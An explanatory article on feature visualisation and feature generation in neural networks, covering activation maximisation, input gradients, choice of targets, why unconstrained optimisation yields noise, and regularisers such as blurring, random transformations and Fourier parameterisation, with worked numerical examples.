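# Feature visualisation and feature generation: optimising inputs to a network with fixed weights

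## Background: asking a trained network what it responds to

Feature visualisation is a way of studying a trained neural network by changing its input. A researcher keeps the network's weights fixed, picks one number that the network computes, and adjusts an image or a text in small steps until that number is very high or reaches some other chosen value. The resulting input is evidence of what the part of the network that computes the number responds to. Feature generation uses the same procedure to produce inputs that have a chosen effect on the network's output. Because researchers know this effect beforehand, they can use the inputs to test methods that claim to explain a network's outputs.

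The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat a range of images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), calls the images that make a cell fire strongly its preferred stimuli. Hubel and Wiesel had to try one image after another, but because every connection in an artificial network can be inspected, researchers can use calculus to work out how to change an image to strengthen the response.

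### From an image to class scores

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 numbers in all. An image classifier is a function that takes those numbers and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" and "truck". It does this in layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer before. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds constants called biases. Training sets the weights and biases, which are then the same for every image, while the activations change with the image.

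In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. The Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) use the example of a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values. The layer computes each output by multiplying every value by its own weight and adding the products, so ten outputs need 10 × 3,072 weights. A nonlinear activation function then transforms each output. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, *x*), which replaces negative values with zero. Without a nonlinear step, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear function.

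A convolutional network keeps an image's two-dimensional layout, which is lost when the image is stretched into one long list. The network uses filters, which are small blocks of weights, for example 5 × 5 × 3. It lays a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 values underneath, and adds the products and a bias to get one number. It then slides the filter along and repeats. A 5 × 5 filter fits into a 32 × 32 image at 28 × 28 positions, and the resulting grid of numbers is called an activation map. Six filters produce six maps, and each filter in the next layer takes all six as input. The six filters need 450 weights and 6 biases, while a fully connected layer with the same number of outputs would need over 14 million weights.

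Pooling layers often sit between convolutions and replace the value at a location with a summary of the values around it, usually their maximum (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). One or more fully connected layers at the end turn the condensed maps into class scores. The features grow more complex from the early layers to the later ones. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) gives edges as an example of an early feature and car headlights as an example of a later one.

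The raw class scores are the logits. A last function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, according to Li and colleagues, and transformers have since taken over. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which adapts an architecture built for text with as few changes as possible. The network cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image becomes 196 patches. It flattens each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length (768 in ViT-Base). It adds a learned position embedding to each vector to mark the patch's location, and puts one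 extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

The sequence $z$ then passes through a stack of identical layers, twelve of them in ViT-Base. Each layer does two things:

$$z' = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')) + z'.$$

LN rescales the vectors. MSA is self-attention, which adds to each vector a weighted mixture of information from the whole sequence. The weights depend on the vectors themselves. MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each vector separately. After the last layer, a classification head converts only the class token into logits. A filter in the first layer of a convolutional network covers a few neighbouring pixels, whereas self-attention can combine information from opposite corners of the image from the first layer on.

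### Neurons, channels, logits and sparse features

A unit is any single number read from the network that a researcher can make the target of optimisation. The smallest is a neuron, such as the activation of one filter at one position. A channel is one filter's whole activation map, covering all positions, which the researcher sums or averages into one number. Transformers have no such filters after the first step, so *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) treats each of the vector's dimensions, collected over all patches, as a channel. A logit is also a unit, and the easiest to interpret because its class has a name. Usage varies, and Nguyen and colleagues use "neuron", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably.

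A unit can also be a combination of neurons. If a layer has 768 channels, its activations at one position are a point in a 768-dimensional space, with each channel as an axis. Any other direction in that space is a weighted mixture of channels, and it also yields a number. Researchers look beyond the axes because single neurons are often hard to describe. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) shows a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic. According to *ADAPT* (2026), which optimises text to activate chosen features of language models, researchers think these models represent far more features than they have dimensions. The features then have to share neurons, as directions that do not line up with the axes.

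A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that searches for those directions. It takes a vector of activations $h$ and computes a much longer vector,

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e(h - b)),$$

from which another matrix has to rebuild $h$. Training rewards accurate rebuilding while it keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes a version that does so with a penalty on the size of the entries; in the variant that *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) sets out, the autoencoder keeps only the *k* largest. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one sparse feature. The hope is that a sparse feature corresponds to one concept. The claim in *ADAPT* is more modest, that these directions are more often tied to a single input feature than neurons are.

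### The gradient with respect to the input

Training starts from weights close to random. The network computes scores for a batch of labelled images, and a loss function measures how far those scores are from the labels. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. Each derivative measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch.

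Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the output backwards, one layer at a time. To reach the weights of an early layer, it computes how the loss depends on the activations of every later layer. One more step gives the derivative with respect to the image. Training doesn't use that derivative, since the images are the data, but it takes almost no extra computation. Backpropagation can also start from any unit instead of a loss. The gradient has the same shape as the input, as Li and colleagues note, so for a 32 × 32 colour image it has 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) says that a neuron's gradient "describes how to change the pixel color to increase the activation of that neuron."

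A unit with two pixels for its input is enough to show this. Suppose its activation is

$$a = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1)$$

and both pixels have the value 0.5, so that $a$ = 0.5. The derivatives are 2 for the first pixel and −3 for the second, which means that $a$ will rise if the first pixel gets brighter and the second darker. A step of one tenth of the gradient takes the pixels to 0.7 and 0.2, and $a$ to 1.8. The weights 2 and −3 and the bias 1 have stayed where they were.

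In this example the gradient is just the list of weights, and it is the same wherever the unit is active. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a similar linear case, a class score $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$ for an image $I$, where the size of each weight directly gives the importance of its pixel. The score that a deep network computes is a highly non-linear function of the image. Around a given image $I_0$ a linear function still approximates it, with

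$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

in place of the weights, but the approximation holds only close by. So the researcher takes a small step, computes the gradient afresh at the new image and steps again, often hundreds of times. Simonyan and colleagues point out how near this is to training. The backpropagation is the same, and only the thing that changes is different, the image instead of the weights.

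The method requires full access to the network's weights and architecture, and without further constraints on the image it mostly produces noise. It does not depend on convolution. Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same procedure to three convolutional networks and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with the logit for "ladybug" as one of the targets. For that target, all four networks produced red and black spotted patterns, though the transformer's were more diffuse and had no clear outlines.

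### What a unit responds to, and what produced one output

Feature visualisation and attribution use the same gradient for different purposes. Feature visualisation looks for what a unit responds to in general, and it needs no particular image to start from. Attribution starts from one input and one output, such as a photograph and the network's "cat" score for it, and looks for the parts of the photograph that produced the score. *Feature Visualization* mentions that some authors had used the term "feature visualization" for attribution.

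*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines attribution formally. Let $F$ be the network's output, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ the input, and $x'$ a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of whatever is in $x$. For images this might be all zeros, or noise. An attribution is then a vector

$$A_F(x, x') = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$. The definition fixes the form of an answer and leaves open how to compute the contributions, and there are now a great many attribution methods that do it differently.

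Simonyan and colleagues did both visualisation and attribution in one paper. For visualisation, they searched for an image with a high class score. For attribution, they took a photograph, ran a single backward pass from the score of one class, and recorded for each pixel the largest absolute derivative among its three colour values. The resulting saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would affect the score most, and they expected these to lie on the object. To check, they derived object locations from the maps and entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, a respectable result for a network trained only on class labels, without marked object positions. This shows that the maps carry information about where the object is, but the challenge did not test whether the network relied on the highlighted pixels.

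### From digits to GoogLeNet, 2009 to 2017

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the term "activation maximization". Researchers could already display the weights of a first layer as pictures. For units in the second and third layers, Lee and colleagues had added up the pictures from the layer below, each weighted by the strength of its connection to the unit, but this ignores the non-linear steps between layers. Another approach was to collect the real images that activate a unit most. Erhan and colleagues thought it was hard to decide how many images to keep, to find what they have in common, and to tell which part of an image was responsible. They proposed searching the whole space of inputs instead.

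Erhan and colleagues trained two networks without labels. One was a deep belief network, a stack of layers that each model the activations of the layer below, and the other was a stack of denoising autoencoders, which learn to restore corrupted inputs. The training data were 2.5 million handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, and 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 × 12 pixels. For each unit, they started the search from random pixels nine times, and were surprised that most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer units produced patterns shaped like digits, and with natural images some units produced corners. When they fed each finished pattern back into the network, it mostly activated its own unit and few others. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, however, the search no longer converged on a single pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked only because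 their data were so simple.

Four years later, Simonyan and colleagues studied a much harder case, a convolutional network that had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Labels made it easier to choose which neuron to maximise, because each output neuron belonged to a known class. Earlier work on a large autoencoder trained without labels had needed a separate set of annotated images to find the right neuron. Simonyan and colleagues' pictures were recognisable, although each mixed several aspects of its class.

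The technique reached the public in June 2015 through *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), a post on Google's research blog that showed images of bananas and other objects generated from random noise. The images for "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm, perhaps because the network had never been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without someone lifting it. They suggested that arms raised the "dumbbell" score in general, whereas an attribution map for one photograph of a weightlifter might have highlighted the arm only in that photograph. The post also described a variant that starts from an ordinary photograph and strengthens whatever a whole layer already responds to, so that a cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes a detailed bird after enough rounds. Google released the code that July as DeepDream, and its images spread widely as a kind of computer art.

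*Feature Visualization* appeared in the online journal Distill in November 2017 and gave the field much of its present vocabulary. It presents images for the channels of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, layer by layer. It also arranges earlier methods by how strongly they constrain the image, from no constraint to a search through real photographs. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in activation space often looked meaningful, though less often than single neurons did, and acknowledges that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt to find such directions.

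### Studying a network, and testing explanations of it

All of this work studied networks, to learn what a unit responds to and sometimes to catch a fault such as the dumbbell's arm. The second use came from a problem with attribution. Different attribution methods, applied to the same network and the same image, highlight different parts, and it is hard to say which is right. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) object to the common practice of comparing attribution maps with outlines people have drawn around objects, since a network may rely on different features than people do. Training a new network on artificial scenes gives more control, but it too may learn something its designers did not intend.

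Their alternative is to use the fixed network's behaviour to establish the right answer. They start with an image of random noise and optimise only a small patch of it, for example so that the patch raises one class's score and leaves another's unchanged. The patch may look like nothing in particular to a person, but its effect on both scores can be measured directly by comparing the scores with and without it. An attribution method is therefore wrong if it attributes the second class's score to the patch.

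## The optimisation loop and the choice of target

Before the search for an input can start, the researcher has to put into a formula what counts as a good one. For activation maximisation the formula is usually

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big].$$

Here $x$ is the input and $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit. The regulariser $R(x)$ penalises inputs the researcher wants to avoid, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. "Arg max" means the input that makes the expression in brackets largest. Simonyan and colleagues used a class score for $a$ and the sum of the squared pixel values for $R$. Recent work keeps the same form. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the summed activations of several neurons that contribute to a prediction. *SALVE* (2025) maximises a sparse feature, with separate penalties on large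 pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels.

### The loop, step by step

The search needs a starting image. Erhan and colleagues drew each pixel at random between 0 and 1, while Simonyan and colleagues began with an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result. A forward pass through the network gives the unit's activation for this image. A backward pass gives the gradient, and the researcher uses it to update the image:

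$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \left( \frac{\partial a}{\partial x} - \lambda \frac{\partial R}{\partial x} \right),$$

where η is the step size and both derivatives are those at the current image $x_t$. The new image goes through the network, and the cycle repeats. Some regularisers are operations instead of penalties, such as a slight blur, and Nguyen and colleagues give a version of the rule that applies the operation to $x_t$ at every step and then adds the gradient of the activation.

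The loop can stop when the activation reaches a threshold or after a set number of steps. Erhan and colleagues stopped when the activation was barely rising. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps for most of its images and found that further steps kept improving the result, but more and more slowly. The final image therefore does not necessarily maximise the activation.

Let the input have two pixels, with activation $a(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, penalty $0.5\lVert x \rVert^2 = 0.5(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ with λ = 1, and step size 0.1. The gradient of the activation minus the penalty is $(3 - x_1,\; 4 - x_2)$. At (0, 0) the gradient is (3, 4), so the first step leads to (0.3, 0.4). The gradient there is (2.7, 3.6), so the second step leads to (0.57, 0.76).

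| Steps taken | Image | Activation | Penalty | Activation minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 2.5 | 0.125 | 2.375 |
| 2 | (0.57, 0.76) | 4.75 | 0.451 | 4.299 |
| Limit | (3, 4) | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Every step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to (3, 4), where the gradient is zero. Beyond that point the activation would still rise, but the penalty would rise faster.

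Without the penalty, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Each step adds 2.5 to the activation, which reaches 250 after a hundred steps and grows without limit. Some bound is therefore necessary even for this simple unit. Erhan and colleagues fixed the length of $x$ instead of penalising it, rescaling the image after each step to the average length of the images in their dataset. With the length fixed at 5, the best image for the two-pixel unit is again (3, 4), and any other length gives a multiple of it. This fits their remark that the best image for a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's own filter.

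The best image depends on the bounds. If each pixel must stay between 0 and 1, as in a real picture, the best image is (1, 1), which no longer shows the difference between the weights 3 and 4. Erhan and colleagues tried this limit on handwritten digits and got worse results, though they did not say why.

In a deep network, the result of the search also depends on the starting image, since there may be many local maxima. From some starting images, the search can't make any progress. For example, the unit max(0, 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 1) from the background section has the value 0 at the image (0, 1) and at nearby images, so the gradient is zero and the image never changes. Erhan and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by maximising the sum that enters the unit, before the non-linear step.

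### From one neuron to a whole layer

The loop is the same for every target except for $a(x)$. In the table, $h_{p,k}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$, and $h_p$ is the list of all channels' activations at that position.

| Target | Quantity to maximise | What the image tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | $h_{p,k}$ | A pattern at one place |
| Channel | $\sum_p h_{p,k}$ | The same pattern across the image |
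| Layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{p,k} h_{p,k}^2$ | Whatever the layer already responds to |
| Direction $v$ | $\sum_p v \cdot h_p$ | What a mixture of channels responds to |
| Logit | $S_c$ | Evidence for class $c$ |
| Probability | $P_c$ | Evidence for class $c$ relative to the other classes |

DeepDream exaggerates what is already in a photograph because its target squares the activations. The derivative of $h^2$ is $2h$ times the derivative of $h$, so a neuron with an activation of 4 has its derivative multiplied by four times as much as a neuron with an activation of 1. If a cloud weakly activates neurons that respond to birds, each step increases their activations, which gives them more influence on the next step.

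Zhu and Cangelosi ran the loop for 1,000 steps on intermediate channels as well as logits, which allows a comparison between layers. In MobileNet, a small convolutional network, channels in the first three blocks mostly produced edges and fine textures. Blocks five to eight produced honeycombs, grids and spirals, and blocks nine to twelve produced fur, eyes and symmetrical shapes like flowers or faces. In the vision transformer, the first two layers produced dots and stripes. By the fifth layer, the patterns were complex and spread over the whole image.

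Zhu and Cangelosi see a trend towards more abstract images in larger models, from MobileNet with 4.2 million parameters to a transformer with 86 million. That was the only transformer they tested, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of architecture. They found the search harder in large transformers and expect it to need better optimisation methods or learned priors, which are generative models that keep the image close to natural data.

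When the target is a direction $v$, an image can score highly on $v \cdot h$ just by making all the activations in $h$ large. *Probing the Probes* (2025) divides by the length of the activation vector, so the score depends only on how closely the directions match. Its targets were concept activation vectors, which are directions that represent concepts people have named, such as "boat" or "horse". A direction can also be a sum of neurons or logits. In *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black and white mosaic. Nguyen and colleagues describe an image optimised for the "castle" and "candle" logits together, which resembles a castle on fire.

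### Logit or probability

Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising a class's logit and, separately, its probability. Maximising the probability gave poor images. They pointed out that a class's probability can rise because the scores of other classes fall. Suppose three classes each have a logit of 2, and so a probability of one third. Raising the first logit to 6 takes its probability to 0.96. Lowering the other two to −2 has the same effect, since the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Maximising the probability may therefore remove evidence for the other classes from the image while adding little evidence for the first.

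*Feature Visualization* also reports better images from logits, but treats the cause as unsettled. The softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) makes this alternative precise with the derivative

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x} = P_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j P_j \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x} \right).$$

The factor $P_c$ shrinks the whole gradient when the probability is small. With 1,000 classes and a starting image of noise, $P_c$ might be around 0.001, so the image hardly changes. The derivative of $\log P_c$ is the same expression without that factor. It still contains the other classes' scores, so if maximising $\log P_c$ produces good images, the suppression of other classes can't be the only reason that maximising $P_c$ produces worse ones.

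The evidence that optimising the logarithm of a probability works better than optimising the raw probability is mixed. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* reports that the logarithm worked well, but its main experiments also used a learned prior, and according to *Feature Visualization*, a strong prior of this kind makes even raw probabilities usable. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried a logarithmic target, it seemed no better than the raw probability.

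Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for the "hartebeest" logit is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, sometimes more strongly than "hartebeest", because the two antelopes look alike. The hartebeest probability, its logarithm, or the hartebeest logit minus the impala logit is a better target for showing what distinguishes a hartebeest from an impala.

### Why optimise, when there are photographs?

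Picking out the photographs in a large collection that most activate the unit is easier than optimising an input, but, as Erhan and colleagues objected, these dataset examples don't show which part of a picture was responsible. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit whose top images show a bird on a branch. The unit might respond to the bird or to the branch, and if every bird in the collection is on a branch, looking at more of the photographs won't show which. *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates causes from correlates. The search changes pixels to raise the activation, and adding a branch wouldn't raise the activation of a unit that responds only to birds.

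Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment whose target was the output of a captioning network. The researchers searched for images that would make it produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got images of branches and trees without birds. They then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and erased the bird. The caption still mentioned a bird. The optimised images suggested a fault that the correctly captioned photograph had hidden, and the edited photograph independently confirmed it.

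Photographs that activate a feature can also be too varied to interpret. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) applied the loop to a version of Stable Diffusion, a network that generates images by removing noise in many steps. The photographs and paintings that activated one sparse feature had no object or texture in common. The optimised images showed coloured strokes from the top left to the bottom right, and the photographs and paintings turned out to share a composition along the same diagonal. However, the search began from an image that the network had generated while the researchers strengthened this feature, rather than from noise. Such images already contained a pattern of grey-beige strokes, so the starting point may have contributed to the result.

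Optimisation can also show what a fixed collection of images can't, such as how an image would have to change to activate a second neuron as well. But the result shows only that these pixels cause a high activation in this image, which may be unlike anything the network receives in use. It doesn't show whether people learn more from such images than from photographs, which researchers have since tested with volunteers.

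### One extreme example

Dataset examples can show the whole range from weak to strong activation, usually with many different images at each level, whereas the optimisation loop generally gives one image at the strong extreme. That image's activation can be far above the normal range. The image for the diagonal feature reached 10.6, while the highest activation that Szokalski and Modrzejewski observed in normal operation was 3 to 4. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) used the loop on a model that predicts brain activity, with the predicted response of a face-selective brain area as the target. The optimised image had face-like features and drove the prediction about four times as high as a photograph of a face did.

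A single image can also hide other things that the unit responds to. The class "bell pepper" includes red, green and yellow peppers, whole and cut, and plain optimisation tends to mix them because different parts of the image drift towards different kinds. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* calls these kinds "facets" and separates them by changing the starting image. The procedure groups the roughly 1,300 training images of a class into ten clusters according to their activations in a late layer, then averages the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster. It runs the loop once from each average. For "grocery store" it produced rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier and a storefront seen from the car park. The method works only for facets that appear in the training images, so it brings back some of the dependence on a dataset that optimisation was meant to remove.

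*Feature Visualization* takes another route. It optimises several images at once and adds a term to the formula that rewards them for differing. For each image it computes a Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions:

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_p h_{p,i}\, h_{p,j}.$$

It then writes each matrix out as one long vector, $g_a$ for image $a$, takes the cosine of the angle between the vectors of every pair of images, and adds the negative sum to the objective:

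$$D = -\sum_{a \neq b} \cos(g_a, g_b), \qquad \cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The sum over positions removes where in the image each channel is active. In an example with two channels and two positions, channel 1 is active at the first position and channel 2 at the second. Swapping the positions leaves $G$ unchanged, so the cosine is 1. If both channels are active at the same position instead, the cosine with the original falls to 0.71. Moving a pattern to another corner therefore does not lower the cosine, and the images have to combine channels in different ways to do so.

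For one unit in GoogLeNet, plain optimisation produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes and edges that all curved downwards. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards. The common element was fur, which suggested that the unit responds to fur. The dataset examples supported this reading, as they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit turned out to respond to several kinds of ball.

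The diversity term can also mislead. Pushing the images to differ sometimes introduces unrelated details, such as the eyes mentioned in *Feature Visualization*, so an eye in a single image is weak evidence that the target responds to eyes. The images may also differ in unnatural ways, with footballs and tennis balls blended instead of separated. Nguyen and colleagues add that nobody knows how different the images should be or how to measure the difference.

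### Units that respond to unrelated things

For the GoogLeNet neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, the diversity term produced images of all three, and no single description covers them. They might share a property that people have failed to notice, but AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* reports that nobody has found one for a similar neuron, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. As the background section explained, the usual view is that features outnumber neurons and have to share them. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) gives the same explanation. Maximising such a neuron raises all the features that share it, whether or not they are related.

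Generating more images of a neuron that responds to several concepts only makes the mixture clearer, so researchers have tried changing the unit they visualise. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) splits a mixed channel into several new channels, each active for one concept, which the loop can then visualise one at a time. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared a layer's raw channels with sparse features of the same layer, without changing the layer itself. Optimising for one raw channel produced a mix of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, and its dataset examples were all animals, of various species. Optimising for a sparse feature produced human figures from several different starting images, and people also appeared in its dataset examples.

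This comparison favours sparse features, but Szokalski and Modrzejewski presented only two raw channels in detail. They also judged the images by eye, since there is no accepted measure of how interpretable an image is. The sparse features were not uniformly clear either, as the human figure appeared at two of the three stages of noise removal they examined, and the images at the third were plain.

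## Why plain optimisation produces noise, and how images are constrained

If only the pixel values are limited, optimisation usually turns random pixels into an image that strongly activates the chosen unit but still looks like noise. Tuning the step size doesn't help, according to *Feature Visualization*. Traces of what the unit detects appear if the search runs long enough, but noise dominates the image. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) call the results a collection of "hacks", such as extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns and repeated motifs with no overall arrangement.

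The frequency of a pattern is how often it repeats over a given distance. A sky that darkens gradually towards the top of a photograph is a low-frequency pattern, while stripes that alternate between black and white at every pixel have the highest frequency an image can contain. In photographs, low-frequency patterns are much stronger than high-frequency ones.

### Why noise excites a unit

The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies because someone has changed the pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice. Yosinski and colleagues cite earlier work that traces such images to the way networks respond nearly linearly to small changes in their input, so the effects of many tiny changes add up.

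A linear unit that receives a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs. If each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, raising the inputs with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, increases the activation by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Steps of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically moving the activation by about 0.015. The change matched to the weights looks like noise where neighbouring weights differ in sign.

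*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) describes the problem as one of lost information. It uses CLIP, a network that converts both images and captions into vectors of 512 numbers. Many different images, including noise as well as natural pictures, must share almost the same vector, so a search that only tries to match the vector does not favour the natural ones. The link with adversarial examples also has some support from training. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained to resist adversarial changes produce high-frequency patterns less often.

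Some of the noise comes from the way convolutional networks shrink an image. A strided convolution moves its filter by two or more pixels at a time. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves in steps of two along a row of seven pixels covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. If its weights are all 1, pixels 3 and 5 count twice in the sum of the outputs and the others count once, so the gradient of the sum is (1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1). Although the filter is uniform, the gradient alternates from pixel to pixel in the middle of the row, and every step of the loop adds that pattern to the image. In two dimensions, the overlaps form a checkerboard. Max pooling also makes the gradient uneven, because it passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window. *Feature Visualization* treats strides and pooling as an important part of the cause but not a full explanation.

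Yosinski and colleagues suggest another cause. In the first layer of the networks they studied, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, and the five with the highest averaged 5.4. To use both kinds, the next layer may need larger weights for the weak, high-frequency ones. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so the high-frequency part of the gradient would then be larger. They call this a tentative hypothesis, and it assumes that a filter's average activation represents its whole range.

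### Penalties and blurring

The simplest remedies penalise noise, but they also penalise patterns that the unit may respond to. The L2 penalty from the previous section, the sum of squared pixel values, has a gradient proportional to the image, so it shrinks every pixel by the same small fraction θ at each step, $x \leftarrow (1-\theta)x$. This stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. Yosinski and colleagues found that too much shrinkage makes the optimisation fail.

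A total-variation penalty targets differences between neighbouring pixels. One common form is

$$R_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j} \left[ (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \right].$$

Rows of four pixels are enough to compare the two penalties.

| Row of pixels | L2 penalty | Total-variation penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Edge (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Ramp (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) | 1.56 | 0.33 |

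The L2 penalty is the same for the stripes and the edge, so it can't remove one and keep the other. Total variation penalises the stripes most, but it also penalises the edge three times as much as the ramp, so it tends to soften outlines.

Blurring the image during the search has a similar effect. A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. If the blur has a width of σ pixels, a wave with *f* cycles per pixel keeps roughly the fraction

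$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

of its strength. With σ = 1, a wave that repeats every 20 pixels keeps 95%, while stripes that alternate with every pixel keep about 1%. Repeated blurring therefore acts like an L2 penalty that grows with frequency, as *Feature Visualization* points out. The cost is again the loss of real edges, since a sharp edge contains high frequencies. A bilateral filter, which averages mainly over neighbours of similar colour, preserves edges better, but *Feature Visualization* considers the improvement slight.

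Yosinski and colleagues combined shrinking and blurring with two kinds of clipping, both meant to blank out areas the unit doesn't need. One sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero. The other removes the pixels that contribute least to the activation. They estimated a pixel's contribution by multiplying each of its colour values by its gradient and adding the products. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four. For the class "gorilla", some of these produced fine detail, some smooth shapes, and some only sparse outlines. The network and the unit were the same each time, so the differences come from the regularisers. The single setting they preferred used no clipping, only very slight shrinking and a one-pixel-wide blur at every fourth step.

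### Random shifts, rotations and scaling

Another remedy is to require that the image still activates the unit after a small random change. If τ is a random transformation, the search becomes

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_\tau \big[\, a(\tau(x)) \,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over transformations. In practice, the researcher draws a new transformation at every step, and the averaging happens over the course of the search.

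In the strided filter example, a shift by one pixel swaps the pixels that count twice with those that count once. The average gradient over the two positions is 1.5 for every pixel in the middle of the row, so the alternating pattern disappears. An eye or a wheel activates its unit in much the same way after the shift, so averaging preserves its gradient.

To counter high-frequency noise, *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that plain optimisation often produces high-frequency artefacts like those in adversarial examples, and used random rotation, scaling and cropping to counter them.

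Transformations lower the activation that the search reaches. When Fel and colleagues removed them from a search on FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the average logit rose from 3.22 to 12.4. Much of what the transformations remove may be noise, but they would also lower the activation of a unit that really responds to a fine texture in an exact position. Fel and colleagues also say that deeper networks need more and stronger transformations.

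### Fourier parameterisation and colour decorrelation

Penalties and transformations change the quantity that the search maximises. Preconditioning leaves that quantity alone and changes the coordinates in which the search takes its steps. Let the image be $x = Sz$, where $S$ is a fixed invertible matrix, and let the search update $z$ instead of $x$. If $g$ is the gradient of the activation with respect to $x$, the chain rule gives $S^T g$ as the gradient with respect to $z$. A step of size η then changes the image by

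$$\Delta x = S\,\Delta z = \eta\, S S^T g.$$

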